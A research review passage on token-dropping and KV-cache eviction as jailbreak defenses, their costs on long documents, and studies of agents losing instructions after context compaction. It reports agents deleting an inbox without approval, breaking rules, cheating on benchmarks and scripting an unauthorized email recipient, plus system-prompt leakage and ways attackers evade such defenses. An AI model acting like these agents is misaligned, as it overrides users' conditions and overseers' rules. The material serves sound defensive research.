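For token dropping, researchers should also record which tokens the defense removes. They can then test the evasiveness dilemma without writing new jailbreaks. They could take existing ones and raise the attention on the harmful request in small steps by changing the attention weights inside the model. At each step, they would note how much of the request survives eviction and whether the full-cache model refuses. If the model starts refusing again before the request is safe from eviction, the dilemma holds for that prompt. If the request becomes safe first, the gap between the two points is the range of attention levels an attacker can use.

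## What forgetting costs in long contexts

A defense that always drops part of the prompt also removes text from harmless prompts, which are the majority. RobustKV, for example, evicts the lowest-ranked 20% of tokens from every prompt, or 20,000 tokens from a prompt of 100,000. Its ranking also can't separate a hidden harmful request from a user's standing instruction if both receive little attention.

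### How likely a fact is to survive

Suppose a defense dropped 20% of tokens at random. A fact that takes ten tokens to state would survive whole with a probability of

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

or about 11%. A three-token name would survive 51% of the time. On average the ten-token fact would lose two tokens, which does little harm if they are "the" and "of" but a lot if one of them is "not" or a digit in a dose.

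Real policies do better on average than dropping tokens independently at random. Neighboring tokens tend to get similar scores, especially under a policy like SnapKV that pools them. If all ten tokens were always kept or dropped together, the fact would survive 80% of the time, and if they formed two independent groups of five, 64%. The lowest-ranked tokens also include a lot of filler, so the tokens the model is using are less likely to be dropped than they would be under random selection.

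That last advantage holds only for the queries that produced the scores. *ForesightKV* (2026) points out that the error for a single query depends on how much attention the evicted entries would have received, but that the policy has to decide once for a whole block of future queries. For example, the notice period in a rental contract may get almost no attention while the user asks about the rent, so the policy evicts it, even though it would get most of the attention ten questions later.

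Losses can be uneven even within a single task. Feng and colleagues repeated their worst-step test on six kinds of task, keeping half the cache and averaging scores in the usual way. At the worst step, the entries they kept held between 28% and 47% of the total importance, with the lowest figures for summarizing reports and completing code.

Some newer policies are designed to anticipate later queries. The model drafts a few tokens from a reduced cache, and the policy scores each prompt token by how much the draft attends to it. *EchoKV* (2026) points out that this is circular, because if the reduced cache already lacks the relevant evidence, the model drafts without it, and the draft's queries are a poor guide to what the real reply would need.

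### Instructions that fade at different rates

Instructions are especially vulnerable to eviction because many matter only in particular situations. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen and colleagues tested how StreamingLLM, SnapKV, TOVA, H2O and K-Norm affect instruction following in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They used the 541 prompts of IFEval, which contain instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a given language. They compressed only the instructions and always took the model's most probable next token.

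Compression reduced accuracy more for some types of instruction than for others. With StreamingLLM, Llama 3 almost always followed instructions about language under light compression, but when the prompt held several instructions, it soon stopped following the language instructions as compression increased. Chen and colleagues ranked the types of instruction by accuracy and found that compression changed the ranking sooner when prompts contained several instructions than when they contained one. This difference suggests that compression policies evict more of some instructions than of others, which Chen and colleagues call eviction bias. Some instructions are also harder to follow from partial information, but that would affect prompts with a single instruction too.

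They then looked at a case where the bias affects security. Companies often tell a model not to reveal its system prompt. The test prompts had a confidentiality rule followed by a directive taken from IFEval. After compressing this system prompt, the researchers either gave the model an ordinary task or asked it to disclose its instructions. They measured leakage by ROUGE-L recall,

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{length of the longest word sequence shared in order}}{\text{length of the directive}}$$

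where the shared words need not be adjacent. A reply that reproduces 15 words of a 20-word directive in order scores 0.75.

Leakage was low under light compression, rose as compression increased, and fell again at very high levels. The model lost the rule first, while it could still follow the directive and therefore repeat it. Under heavier compression, it lost the directive too and had nothing left to reveal. The two-threshold hypothesis predicts the same curve for harmful requests. The parallel is imperfect because the rule here was in the prompt, whereas a jailbreak works against refusals learned in training.

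Directive following stayed good even at high compression while the confidentiality rule failed, so an operator looking only at task performance would have missed the problem.

The order of instructions made a large difference. When the researchers put the directive before the rule, directive following deteriorated very quickly. They traced this to how much of each instruction the eviction policies kept. StreamingLLM and SnapKV were the most uneven, keeping much more of the directive than of the rule when the rule came first. Reversing the order shifted evictions towards the directive, though not by an equal amount.

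Chen and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this. StreamingLLM favors whatever comes last. SnapKV does too when its observation window falls inside the second instruction, because that window attends mostly to its own instruction. H2O favors later text because tokens attend more to their neighbors. K-Norm slightly favors earlier text, and TOVA kept more of the confidentiality rule in either position, perhaps because the rule is worded as a command.

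A second test used TREC, a LongBench task in which the model classifies questions using examples. The pattern was similar with prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 words and weaker with 2,000 to 3,000. With 3,000 to 4,000 words, the model leaked its instructions even without compression, so the test can't show eviction's effect at that length.

### Whitelisting and fair eviction

Chen and colleagues tried two repairs without enlarging the cache. One of them, whitelisting, requires the policy to keep certain tokens. If the budget is *b* entries and *w* tokens are whitelisted, the policy fills the remaining *b* − *w* entries using its usual scores. With a 200-token system prompt and 70% compression, the budget is 60 entries, so protecting 15 tokens leaves 45 for everything else. The researchers protected only the core of the confidentiality rule. They stopped at 70% compression because beyond that the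 protected tokens no longer fit in the budget.

Fair eviction doesn't require anyone to pick words. It divides the system prompt into parts and keeps the same share of each. For two parts *X* and *Y* with $n_X$ and $n_Y$ tokens, of which the policy keeps $b_X$ and $b_Y$, the condition is

$$\frac{b_X}{n_X} = \frac{b_Y}{n_Y}$$

If a 90-token rule and a 30-token directive share 48 cache entries in proportion to their length, the rule gets 36 and the directive gets 12. Within each part, the policy ranks tokens as before, except that SnapKV, H2O and TOVA count only attention from inside the same part. Otherwise, attention from the last instruction would still determine which tokens of the first one rank as important.

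Chen and colleagues scored each repair by averaging the gain in directive accuracy and the reduction in leakage. For instance, if accuracy fell by 0.04 and leakage by 0.48, the score would be (−0.04 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.22. The table shows the average improvement for compression between 40% and 70%.

| Policy | Whitelisting, Llama 3 | Whitelisting, Qwen2.5 | Fair eviction, Llama 3 | Fair eviction, Qwen2.5 |
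|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

StreamingLLM gained the most, as expected, since it otherwise ignores content. Several of the smaller gains were no larger than the variation between compression levels. Most gains shrank when the average also included compression of 10% to 30%, and fair eviction then made K-Norm on Qwen2.5 slightly worse (−0.007). Neither repair slowed generation by more than about 7%, but whitelisting noticeably slowed the compression step.

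Equal shares are also somewhat arbitrary, because a ten-word prohibition may need every word while a page of style advice can lose half of its words. Chen and colleagues tried settings between ordinary and fair eviction, and fully fair eviction was among the best choices more often than ordinary eviction was. They tested only system prompts compressed in advance, where the boundaries between instructions are known. In a live conversation, those boundaries have to be identified first.

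### Tasks that suffer behind a stable average

Losses on long documents vary just as much between tasks. Feng and colleagues compressed each document before the model saw the question, as happens when a user asks several questions about one file. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with 20% of the cache kept, whereas RobustKV keeps 80%.

| LongBench task | Full cache | SnapKV | DefensiveKV |
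|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about research papers (Qasper) | 44.7 | 28.2 | 40.5 |
| Questions about one document (MultiFieldQA) | 55.8 | 29.7 | 46.2 |
| Questions across documents (2WikiMQA) | 48.9 | 29.6 | 38.4 |
| Summaries (GovReport) | 34.4 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
| Classifying from examples (TREC) | 73.0 | 48.5 | 68.0 |
| Finding the right passage | 99.5 | 79.5 | 100.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 92.4 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
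| Code completion (LCC) | 63.4 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 49.2 | 40.2 | 46.7 |

DefensiveKV lost little on average, but its performance dropped 21% on questions that span multiple documents. SnapKV lost almost half its score on MultiFieldQA but nothing on trivia, where the model may be able to answer many of the questions without the context.

The rise in code completion was measured on LCC, which scores short completions by their similarity to the original. *VeriCache* (2026) describes a harder task, in which a model had to add a feature to a codebase of about 280,000 characters. The model wrote correct code with the full cache, but with a quarter of the cache its code went clearly wrong after about 200 lines. Similarity scores can hide this kind of failure.

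Retrieval tends to stay accurate as the cache shrinks, then fail suddenly. *Verify Before You Fetch* (2026) tested Qwen3 4B on 32,000-token prompts from RULER with KVzip, which keeps the cache entries most useful for reconstructing the text. The model's score for finding one hidden item among many similar ones fell from 100 to 68 with an eighth of the cache, to 4 with a sixteenth and to 0 with a thirty-second. Its question-answering score fell more gradually, from 76 to 64 with an eighth and to 34 with a sixteenth.

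Dropping tokens is more likely to harm answers that depend on several facts than answers that depend on one. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) found that compression degraded multi-step reasoning faster than direct retrieval. Part of the reason is that every necessary fact has to survive. If each of three facts has an independent 90% chance of surviving, all three survive only 73% of the time.

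The evidence is more reassuring at the retention rate that RobustKV uses. *CriticalKV* (2025) tested how well a model retrieves strings from a very long context over five turns of conversation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.2 with the full cache. With Ada-KV compression, it scored 52.0 when it kept 80% of the cache, 41.2 at 60% and 19.4 at 40%. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) found that performance on its tasks stayed stable as long as the model kept more than 40% of the cache, but that shorter prompts were more vulnerable to compression. Jailbreak defenses process many short prompts, so results from long documents may understate what an ordinary chat loses.

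A stable average can also hide individual errors. *KVDiagnosis* (2026) counted how often compression made a correct answer wrong across 2,600 test items. In the mildest setting, where eviction policies kept 75% of the cache, TOVA, Ada-KV and SnapKV stayed within 0.3 points of the full-cache average. These three policies and a method that reduces numerical precision still turned 0.8–2.0% of correct answers into wrong ones. The pooled rate across all methods tested, including much weaker ones, was 7–10% in the mildest setting and 36–46% in the harshest.

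Users may have no way to notice errors caused by eviction, a problem that *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) calls "silent failure". In its tests, signals such as the model's uncertainty about its next token did no better than chance at detecting these errors. Eviction did almost no harm on real tasks when the policy had access to the question, even with 25–50% of the cache, but it did damage when the system compressed the history before the question arrived. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026), which proposes its own eviction method, also warns that users may not see the errors, and advises operators to check accuracy at the exact compression level they plan to use.

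This problem arises naturally in conversations, because earlier text stays in the cache while new questions keep arriving. A survey, *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), describes policies like H2O as unsuitable for conversations, since a later turn may need the tokens they delete. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) reports that scattered deletions can harm the output even when the cache keeps 99% of its entries. The share of entries kept is therefore only a rough guide to how much the output suffers.

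Dropping tokens improved performance in at least one study. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) trained a policy to decide what to keep in long conversations about images. A Gemini 2.5 Flash judge scored the model higher with this policy than with its full cache at every budget tested, and 14% higher at a budget of 512. Removing distracting material can evidently help, but the policy was trained on conversations from the same collection as the test, so the result is weak evidence about a fixed rule for dropping low-ranked tokens.

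### Agents that lost their instructions

The clearest real cases of forgotten instructions come from agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the system replaces a long history with a shorter version, usually a summary. Yue wrote, in a post quoted by Willison, that during the compaction the agent "lost my original instruction."

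Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without approval in 100 sessions. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the user's condition. Repeating the condition after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

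Wang and colleagues also planted standing instructions in three kinds of long session. The methods they tested kept only 17% of the instructions on average, and lost those about how to carry out a task most often. Having a small model compile the instructions from the user's messages into a separate list raised retention above 90%.

Task scores can stay high even when compaction drops rules from the context. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating. As judged by Claude Sonnet 5, the first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth about two, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. For the two models with the longest context windows, compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to task performance. An agent can reread its files to see what it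 was building, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules does not explain it.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

*AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an October incident report from OpenAI about an agent inside the company whose context was reset mid-task. The agent then turned to an unrelated malicious task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to an email, but never ran them.

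Compaction and cache eviction lose information differently, so these failure rates don't carry over from one to the other. A summary is written by selecting content, and *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes it as a prediction about what the session will need, whereas an eviction policy selects tokens only by their scores. After compaction, the model starts again from the new text, so an omitted rule has no further effect unless other text reflects it. After eviction, later cache entries still carry some of the rule's influence, which may reduce the harm. A person can also read a summary and notice what is missing, and some systems tell the agent that its history has been summarized. Eviction gives neither the user nor the model such a warning.

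LLMLingua-2, another method in Wang and colleagues' comparison, is closer to token dropping because it uses a small classifier to delete tokens from the text. It kept essentially none of the planted instructions, but the compression was heavy, so a defense that drops 20% of tokens should do much better. Such a defense still has a similar weakness. An instruction not to do something becomes useful only when the model would otherwise do it, and both summaries and attention scores are made before then.

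### Who decides what to protect

Whitelisting works if someone trustworthy chooses the list. This is straightforward for a company's system prompt, because the company writes the text and the server can identify where it ends. The server could exempt the prompt from eviction before any user's message arrives, and protecting both ends of the cache already keeps part of it.

The rules that users and documents bring into a conversation are harder to protect. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, compacted the history and then asked for something the rule forbade. Across seven models, the share of sessions that broke the rule rose from 0% to 30% after compaction, as measured by a program that checked the agents' actions. In a test on three models, violations did not increase when the rule was in the protected system message. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was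 a user's instruction, 45 when it came from stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

Violations of company-specific policies rose by 50 points, but violations of general safety norms rose by only 6, because the models often refuse requests that violate those norms without being told to. Refusal training is stored in the model's weights, which eviction doesn't change. A defense that drops part of the prompt therefore weakens a user's or company's own rules more than the model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, as long as the model can still recognize the harm.

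Chen and colleagues suggest automating whitelisting by having a model or a filter find the important passages in any text. But an attacker who supplies part of the text can try to influence what the filter protects. *Governance Decay* found that content supplied to an agent could make a summary more likely to omit a rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke rules in 4% of sessions after ordinary compaction and 19% when the supplied material was bulky. Another model resisted a fixed version of the attack but broke rules 65% of the time against an optimized one. Re-inserting the rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to 0% in the main tests.

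Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by building their separate list only from the user's messages, so a web page or email can't add entries to it. This helps when the user is honest but a document contains an attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so protecting everything the user presents as important would also protect the harmful request.

Fair eviction conflicts similarly with RobustKV, which relies on evicting a larger share of the harmful request than of the wrapper around it. If a defense evicts 20% of the prompt but applies that rate to the request and the wrapper separately, 12 tokens of a 15-token request survive, however low they rank.

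How much of a rule survives also depends on whether the budget is a percentage or a fixed number of entries. If a 2,000-token prompt contains a 100-token rule and the budget is 1,000 tokens, fair eviction keeps 50 tokens of the rule. If an attacker supplies a document that lengthens the prompt to 20,000 tokens, the same budget keeps only 5. A 50% budget would still keep 50, and a whitelist would keep all 100. The safest arrangement is probably to protect the operator's text by its position and use a percentage for the rest, though users' own rules would remain exposed.

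### Making the forgetting reversible

Efficiency methods delete cache entries to free memory, but a jailbreak defense doesn't have to delete them. Ni and Lao point out that RobustKV reports no memory savings, so a system could hide the low-ranked tokens for one reply and keep them in storage for the next.

Inference engineers already have several ways of doing this. According to the 2026 survey, a variant of RocketKV for conversations keeps every entry in memory and limits only which ones the model uses in the current turn. InfLLM, which Garcia describes, moves evicted entries to the computer's main memory and fetches them when needed. *Verify Before You Fetch* combines eviction with a coarse two-bit record of the cache. With a sixteenth of the cache, it averaged 86.3 on RULER, compared with 19.1 for KVzip alone and 87.9 for the full cache.

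A system that brings back whatever the reply needs would also bring back a harmful request, so better recovery leaves less protection. *VeriCache* uses the full cache to make the final output match what the model would have written without compression. This spares ordinary users the errors that forgetting causes, but a jailbreak that works on the full cache would also work again. *KV-Rescue* (2026) pairs a large model that has a reduced cache with a small helper that sees the full context, and recovers 87% of the accuracy lost on mathematics problems. In a jailbreak, the helper would see the whole request.

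For safety, the hidden tokens should stay hidden until the reply is finished. The system can restore them before the next turn and rank everything again for the new question. An honest user who asks about the notice period on turn ten would then have a fair chance of getting it. But the defense would have to run on every turn, because the restored text includes any earlier harmful request.

When a defense discounts tokens without deleting them, the loss can be temporary. SafePTR removes tokens for two layers and then restores them, and Token Highlighter could recompute its weights for each new message. But shrinking an embedding to 30% of its length may still lose a digit or a name, and neither defense has been tested on conversations where a detail becomes important several turns later.

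Recomputation removes the influence of evicted tokens on later cache entries, but it doesn't restore the tokens. Reprocessing 80% of a prompt takes between 64% and 80% of the original computation, depending on how much of the work is attention, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. The delay is trivial for a short chat, but for a 100,000-token file it could nearly double the wait for the first word.

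The remaining option is to leave most prompts alone and apply the defense only when a detector finds a prompt suspicious. If the detector flags a share *d* of attacks, the overall attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = (1-d)\,A_0 + d\,A_1$$

where $A_0$ is the rate without the defense and $A_1$ the rate with it. With *d* = 0.9, $A_0$ = 80% and $A_1$ = 10%, the result is 17%. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts and forgetting costs those prompts five points of quality, the average cost is only 0.15 points.

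If the system drops tokens only from prompts that a detector flags, a user flagged by mistake gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. But an attacker can then succeed by beating either the detector or the token dropping. Adaptive attacks usually beat the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, and the system doesn't drop tokens from an attack that the detector misses. Dropping tokens from every prompt closes this gap but makes more answers worse.

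### Which defenses have faced long inputs

Few of the defenses have had a serious test on long documents. The table lists how their developers measured ordinary use.

| Defense | Test of ordinary use | Long documents? |
|---|---|---|
| AnchorKV | 16 LongBench tasks | Yes |
| Safe-CAM | Document questions and summaries | Yes |
| Token Highlighter | 805 short instructions | No |
| Attention Sharpening | Win rate on instructions | No |
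| SafePTR | Questions about images | No |
| Erase-and-check | Share of safe prompts accepted | No |

RobustKV is missing because neither Ni and Lao nor *MetaDefense* gives a long-document score for it. Ada-KV's results at 80% retention suggest that RobustKV would lower scores only slightly on average, but the methods differ. Ada-KV adjusts how much of the cache it keeps for each attention head, and RobustKV may also recompute the cache.

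AnchorKV's modest loss on LongBench is the best available evidence of how much a defense that drops tokens by design hurts long-context performance. However, LongBench asks one question per document, and FastKV's token scores depend on the end of the prompt, where the question usually is, so the test favors the defense. Multi-turn tests would be harder because the policy has to choose which tokens to keep before the question arrives.

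Long-document scores also don't show whether the defense still works at that length. In a 100,000-token prompt, a harmful 15-token request competes with far more tokens for attention, and so does every harmless sentence. Chen, Zhou and colleagues included no jailbreaks in their tests with long filler text. A proper test would put jailbreaks and harmless tasks into documents of the same length, run both at the same settings, and ask some of the harmless questions only after the defense has dropped tokens.
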